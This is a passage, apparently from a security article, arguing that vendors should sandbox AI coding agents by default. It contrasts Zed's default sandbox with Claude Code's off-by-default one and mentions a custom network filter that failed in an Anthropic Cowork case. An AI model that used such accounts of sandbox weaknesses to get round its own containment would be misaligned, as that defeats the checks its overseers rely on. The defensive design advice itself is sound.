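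Users who never open the settings get only the protection that vendors turn on by default. Thoughtworks' *Sandboxed execution for coding agents* (2026) calls sandboxing a sensible default rather than an optional extra. Zed now sandboxes its agent's terminal and web-fetching tools by default, blocking network access and any writes to the .git folder or outside the project. Claude Code's sandbox is still off by default. Vendors could also run MCP servers and hooks inside the sandbox and refuse to run commands when it fails to start. Where possible, they should build on established components. In Anthropic's products, the standard sandbox and VM software held, but a network filter the company had written itself failed in the Cowork case.
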